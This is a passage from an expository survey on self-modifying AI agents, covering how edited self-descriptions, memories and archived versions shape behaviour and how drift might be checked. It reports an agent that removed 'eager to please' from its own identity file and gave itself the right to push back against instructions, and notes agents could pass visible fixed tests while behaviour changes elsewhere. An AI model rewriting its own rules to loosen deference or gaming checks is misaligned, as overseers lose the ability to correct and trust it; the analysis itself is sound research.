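This resembles the calculator whose description of division was also the rule it followed, but here the description controls behavior much less tightly. The calculator executed its rule exactly, while a language model's response to a sentence in its prompt also depends on its training, its memories and the user's request. Changes in behavior also don't update the description. If something else makes the agent's answers longer, the sentence about short answers stays in the file until someone edits it. And some descriptions don't become true by being written down. For example, writing "I never make mistakes in arithmetic" doesn't improve an agent's arithmetic.

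### Restoring the description but not the memories

Tallam tested what happens when someone restores an agent's old self-description after the agent has stored memories under a new one. The agent ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. Its instructions in the original description were to be careful, thorough and open about uncertainty, while those in the edited version were to be concise and decisive, with few caveats. While the edited description was in place, a user who wanted fast answers sent the agent five messages, in one of which the user asked it to remember that speed mattered more to the team than completeness. The agent decided which of these exchanges to store.

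There were four conditions:

- **Control:** the original description and no memories.
- **Edit only:** the edited description and no memories.
- **Edit and memory:** the edited description and the stored memories.
- **Reverted:** the original description again, with the memories still in place.

In each condition, the agent gave advice on five ambiguous problems: a security patch that might break a customer's system, a suspicious payment, a possible data breach that a customer had to be told about, a contract with a vague clause, and a barely tested software fix. A larger model, GPT-4.1, scored the answers from 1 to 7. The "edited trait" score measures how closely an answer fits the concise, decisive style.

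| Score | Control | Edit only | Edit and memory | Reverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for action | 3.0 | 6.0 | 6.4 | 5.2 |
| Thoroughness | 7.0 | 4.4 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Awareness of uncertainty | 7.0 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Edited trait | 2.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 5.4 |
| Agreement with current description | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 3.6 |

The edit raised the trait score from 2.0 to 7.0, and restoring the description lowered it only to 5.4. Tallam divides the change that remained by the whole change:

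(5.4 − 2.0) ÷ (7.0 − 2.0) = 3.4 ÷ 5.0 = 0.68

About two-thirds of the change remained after the description was restored, as measured by a ratio where 0 would mean that the old behaviour had fully returned and 1 that restoring the description had no effect. The ratio depends on which score is used. It is 0.65 for preference for action, but 0.94 for thoroughness and for awareness of uncertainty.

The last row is the most relevant to self-models. The restored description was word for word the one that had fitted the agent perfectly in the control condition, but the memories had made it a poor description of the agent, and agreement with it fell from 7.0 to 3.6.

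The study used only one model and five tasks, apparently with one answer per task in each condition, which would make 20 answers in total. It also lacked a control agent that kept the original description throughout and received the same five messages. That agent might have become just as hasty, because the messages were requests for haste. If so, the edited description had no lasting effect of its own and the agent was doing what it remembered a user asking for, though the restored description would still be inaccurate.

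Tallam's follow-up collected 240 answers from two small models, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. This time the memories were 50 ordinary technical questions and answers that expressed no preference for speed. Tallam measured how much each answer differed in meaning from the matching control answer, instead of asking a model for scores. The average ratios were 0.78 and 0.80, which seems to confirm the first result.

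However, the follow-up doesn't show that the edited personality survived. The reverted agents' answers were 0.149 and 0.145 from the control answers, and editing the description without adding any memories had produced distances of 0.153 and 0.130. Tallam acknowledges that almost any change to what a model reads might move its answers about that far. The control answers were compared only with themselves, so there is no measure of how much two answers from an unchanged agent would differ.

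Clearing the memories as well would have given the model exactly the same input as in the control condition, so its behaviour would have had to return to normal, apart from random variation. The problem in the first experiment was that the rollback covered only one of the two things that had changed.

### Edits that affect other tasks

Agents also rewrite their instructions to get better at particular tasks, which can change how they handle others. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* measured the size of these effects and also found that agents sometimes reverse their own policies. All its agents ran on Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash with frozen weights.

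In some of the tasks, the user left out a detail that the agent needed. The unmodified agents asked for it only about 4–6% of the time and usually guessed. After 50 practice tasks of this kind, an agent that rewrote its prompt with the GEPA method asked 29.8% of the time. It then practised on 50 similar tasks that included every detail and penalised needless questions. When tested again on the first kind of task, it asked only 11.2% of the time, and its success rate had fallen by 13 percentage points.

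The Meta-Harness method can edit an agent's memory files and control code as well as its prompt. With this method, the share of tasks in which the agent asked rose to 60.8% and then fell to 8.5%. The agent had written its rule about asking in its prompt, memory and skill files (saved instructions for particular kinds of work). A single later edit overwrote all three, so extra copies of a rule give little protection if the same edit can reach them all.

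Some edits hurt an agent's performance on tasks it had not yet seen. In one sequence, the agents first practised on two sets of database queries and wrote themselves firm instructions to explore and test before answering. Those instructions lowered their success on tasks with missing details by 6.8 points under GEPA and 4.8 under Meta-Harness, because the agents now looked things up when they should have asked the user. If they had estimated their ability at such tasks before the edits, the estimate would now be too high, and they had no failures on those tasks to alert them.

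Later in that sequence, GEPA condensed seven sections about databases, totaling 3,386 characters, into one of 1,034 characters. A 4-point gain on one of the databases had disappeared by the end.

Keeping every old memory doesn't solve the problem. ReasoningBank, a third method, leaves the prompt unchanged and stores a note after each task. For a new task, it gives the model the one note from the most similar earlier task. After practising on both kinds of user request, the agent retrieved a note from the other kind for 52% of the tasks with missing details, and success on those tasks fell by 8 points. All the older notes were still stored, but the model was often reading different ones. To predict the agent's behaviour from its memory, one also has to know which note it will retrieve.

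These methods did help overall. Averaged over four sequences of tasks, the agents finished 3.7 points above their starting success rate with GEPA, 2.5 with ReasoningBank and 1.4 with Meta-Harness.

### Revising a stated identity

*MICROVERSE* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that revise what they say about themselves. It placed 25 agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, in a simulated desert where an agent dies if it runs out of water. Each agent had a fixed original profile and an editable current one, both listing its values, moral boundaries, personality and goals. The profiles ranged from deeply helpful to ruthless. Once an agent had stored enough important memories, it compared its two profiles and decided whether to revise the current one. The simulation also saved the current profile at regular intervals, so the record didn't depend on when agents chose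 to revise it.

In nine runs, the agents added 111 moral boundaries, and 27 of these were about self-deception. One agent wrote, "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." In a separate test of how many memories should trigger a revision, only 8 of 75 agents changed their profiles. Many died early, which left them less time to make changes.

Ng and colleagues warn that an agent's self-description, its behaviour and the underlying model's preferences may differ. The simulation doesn't make agents obey their stated boundaries, and the study didn't test whether agents that renounced self-deception acted differently afterwards. One agent, a trader called Hale, revised its identity five times in a single run without completing a trade. The new boundaries may also reflect the set-up, since showing an agent two versions of itself and asking whether it has changed encourages it to describe personal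 growth. Claude's training may encourage that kind of language too.

In *Model Medicine*, Jeong (2026) recounts an anecdote from outside the laboratory in which an agent compared versions of its own SOUL.md and found 14 changes in 30 days, 12 of which it had made itself. It had removed the phrase "eager to please" and given itself the right to push back against instructions. The agent asked whether this was growth or drift and said it didn't know.

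A case report, M-CARE's *Audience-Driven Shell Drift (ADSD)* (2026), appears to describe the same agent, under the name Hazel_OC, but reports 23 edits in four weeks. The agent attributed 48% of the changes to upvotes on a social network for AI agents. The conflicting counts are a good reason to doubt the details. Even an accurate comparison of the files would show only which words had changed, not why. The explanation about upvotes is the agent's interpretation, which neither account tests.

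### What a version history preserves

Hazel_OC made its comparison with Git, a program that stores successive versions of files. Git can show which lines differ between any two versions (a diff) and restore an old version (a rollback). An agent with such a history might not need a separate self-model, since it could look up what it is and what it used to be.

A version history works very well for questions about text. It can show whether version 12 contained a certain rule, when the rule disappeared and what replaced it. It also preserves the order of changes and includes those that a later edit cancelled, whereas the total weight difference between two neural networks does neither. Like the Gödel machine's dated axioms, its entries don't go out of date.

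Questions about behaviour are harder to answer, because a diff might show that an agent deleted "ask before paying" but not how often it used to ask. The agent could find out by running version 12 again, but it would need everything that shaped that version's behaviour, including its memories, tools, retrieval method and language model. Tallam's reverted condition shows that restoring the description alone can be misleading.

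If an agent rolls back a failed change by restoring all its files, including its notes, it also loses what it learned from the failure and may make the same change again. Its history of changes therefore has to be stored somewhere the rollback doesn't reach.

### Agents that keep their earlier versions

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) keeps an archive of this kind. The system starts with one simple coding agent built on a frozen language model. In each round, it picks an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few successors. That agent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes an improvement and edits a copy of its code. The system then tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

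After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems on SWE-bench, a test that uses real software projects, compared with 20% for the original. When the researchers removed the archive, so that each new agent had to build on the latest working one, the best result was only 23%. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents. With an archive, the search can keep building on a weaker agent for a while and still return to an older one if the results don't improve.

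This shows that saved versions are useful for recovering from bad rewrites and trying different routes, but not that the agents understood their own history. Only 51.3% of the new agents could still edit code, and the system discarded the rest, so an agent that studied only the archive would greatly overestimate how well its rewrites turn out.

The same research shows why a history should record the language model as well as the code. Zhang and colleagues developed their best agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then ran the same code with other models. It solved 33.0% of 200 SWE-bench problems with OpenAI's o3-mini and 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a description of its abilities with one model would have been badly wrong with the other.

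A successor system lets agents read the whole archive and edit the part of themselves that writes modifications. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of these agents built their own records without being told to. One wrote a program that stored each generation's score and measured improvement as the average of the latest five scores minus the average of the five before them.

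Agents also kept written notes. In one task, they had to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. According to one agent's notes, generation 55 was right 63% of the time but rejected too many papers. Generation 64 was right 61% of the time and had the best balance. Generation 66 had dropped to 52% and accepted nearly everything, which the agent attributed to an overcorrection in generation 65. The agent then planned stricter criteria for the next version.

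These notes are a self-model built from a version history. Most of their statements will stay true because they refer to numbered generations, but the label of "latest" on generation 66 will be false one generation later. The explanation about overcorrection is less certain than the scores because it is a hypothesis about why they changed.

Some evidence suggests that such records are useful. The researchers moved agents from earlier runs to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. After 50 rounds, the best agents descended from these had a median score of 0.63, while those descended from the original agent scored 0. Nearly all the benefit came from the part of the agent that writes modifications. *Hyperagents* attributes this largely to features such as score tracking and memory, but the experiment moved that whole part at once, so it doesn't show how much the records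 contributed.

Scores in an archive also leave out something that a self-modifying agent would particularly want to know, which is whether a version is a good starting point for further changes. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that an agent's own score is only a weak guide to this. They use the results of the agent and all its descendants instead:

estimate = (tests passed by the agent and its descendants) ÷ (tests taken by the agent and its descendants)

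Suppose agent A passes 4 tests out of 10, and its two successors pass 7 and 8. Pooling the three results gives A an estimate of 19/30, or 63%. Agent B passes 6 out of 10, but its successors pass 2 and 1, so its estimate is 9/30, or 30%. Although B is the better programmer, A produces better successors. A history can show this only after the successors exist, so it doesn't remove the need for prediction.

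### A changed reader

A self-modifying agent can misread an accurate history of its own changes, because those changes may also affect how it interprets the history. Suppose version 12 of an agent had the rule "be careful with payments" and always asked a person to approve them. Over the next few versions, the agent adds many notes to its memory that use "careful" to mean checking the account number. Version 20 then reads the old rule and wrongly concludes that version 12 checked account numbers.

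A serious objection to treating a version history as a complete self-model is that preserving a text doesn't preserve how a system interprets it. Similarly, locking a file doesn't protect the meaning of the dates in it if an update changes how the program reads them. Adding a glossary to the history would help a little, but a later version of the system might misread the glossary too.

The agent can check its interpretation by turning it into a prediction. Version 20 reads the history and predicts what version 12 would do with ten test payments. A separate program then runs version 12 on the same payments and counts the matches, so the check doesn't depend on how anyone understands the word "careful". If version 12 asks for approval all ten times and version 20 predicted this only twice, version 20 has misread the record.

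Version 20 could misread the result of the check, but that matters less if the agent doesn't have to interpret it. A program in the agent's fixed kernel, which the agent can't edit, could automatically restore the old version whenever there were too few matches. Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine similarly can't change how the archive works or how the system selects agents from it. In the main *Hyperagents* experiments, the agents couldn't change evaluation or selection either. However, a mistake in these fixed parts will affect every generation.

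*Persistent Identity in AI Agents* proposes a simpler check that doesn't require running the old version. The agent answers a fixed set of questions, and a program converts the answers into a string of bits called a hash. The program compares this hash with one saved earlier and reports drift if more than a certain number of bits differ. This works only if similar answers produce similar hashes. With the hashes programmers normally use to detect tampering, changing one word would alter about half the bits, so harmless rewording would look like a major change in the agent. Even a suitable hash would show only that the answers had changed. Saving the answers themselves would be more useful, because a later version of the agent or a person could see how they had changed.

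Fixed tests cover only some situations, and an agent that can see them might learn to pass them while its behaviour changes elsewhere. Hiding the test questions from the agent reduces this risk. Similarly, Tallam expects that if people treat a stable self-description in SOUL.md as proof of a stable agent, the file may stay the same while the agent's memories change its behaviour.

Running an old version may also become impossible. Many agents use a company's language model over the internet, so they can save their own files but not the model. If the company withdraws the model, only version 12's text and any test results saved while it still ran will remain. The agent can compare its present answers with the saved ones, but it can no longer ask version 12 a new question.
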